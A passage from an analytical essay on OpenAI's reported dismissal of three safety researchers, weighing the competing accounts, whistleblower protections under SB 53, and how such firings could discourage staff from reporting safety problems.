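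Both accounts could also be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly against them than it would have against a product manager. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what information OpenAI thinks they shared and with whom, which written rule each of them broke, and what happened to other employees who broke it. OpenAI disclosed none of this in the statements these outlets quoted. The House Democrats sent OpenAI eleven sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked, among other things, what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

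OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it fired in 2024 over an alleged leak, had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign and had written an internal memo about security. In *OpenAI #8*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz sets out Aschenbrenner's version and warns that it is only one side, though OpenAI had not answered it more than a week later. Two such disputes in under three years make it somewhat more likely that OpenAI treats awkward safety staff harshly. But that reading of both cases comes mainly from dismissed employees, and a company with valuable secrets will sometimes have to fire people who did leak them.

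SB 53 would probably not have helped much. Korbak's job seems to fit its definition of a protected employee, and Balesni's may too, while Wang's is less certain. But the law's list of people an employee can report to does not include METR or Redwood. As written, it would not protect someone OpenAI fired for telling Greenblatt about a catastrophic danger, though it would protect the same person for telling the attorney general. The third of the four principles from 2024 would have covered the conversation with Greenblatt, as long as it revealed no trade secrets.

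If the three had also complained to a manager about such a danger, they could sue on that basis. They would first have to show that the complaint contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could therefore make OpenAI disclose the details it has withheld, though probably not quickly.

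The dismissals can do harm even if OpenAI was right. Suppose ten people notice a serious problem and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one speaks up is 89%. If the firings frighten them so that each has only a 5% chance, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%. In a secret project where only three people know of the problem, it falls from 49% to 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show why fear does the most damage where the fewest people can see what is happening. OpenAI could reduce that fear by explaining which conduct it punished, so that other employees know what is still safe. Wang inferred from its silence that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

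The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict what outside auditors could see. The work with METR didn't end, since METR was among the four organisations that OpenAI named in November. Whether OpenAI restricted auditors' access is harder to judge without knowing the scope that METR agreed to. METR will also need someone at OpenAI to do what Korbak did during the summer review, and that person will know Korbak's account of why he lost his job.
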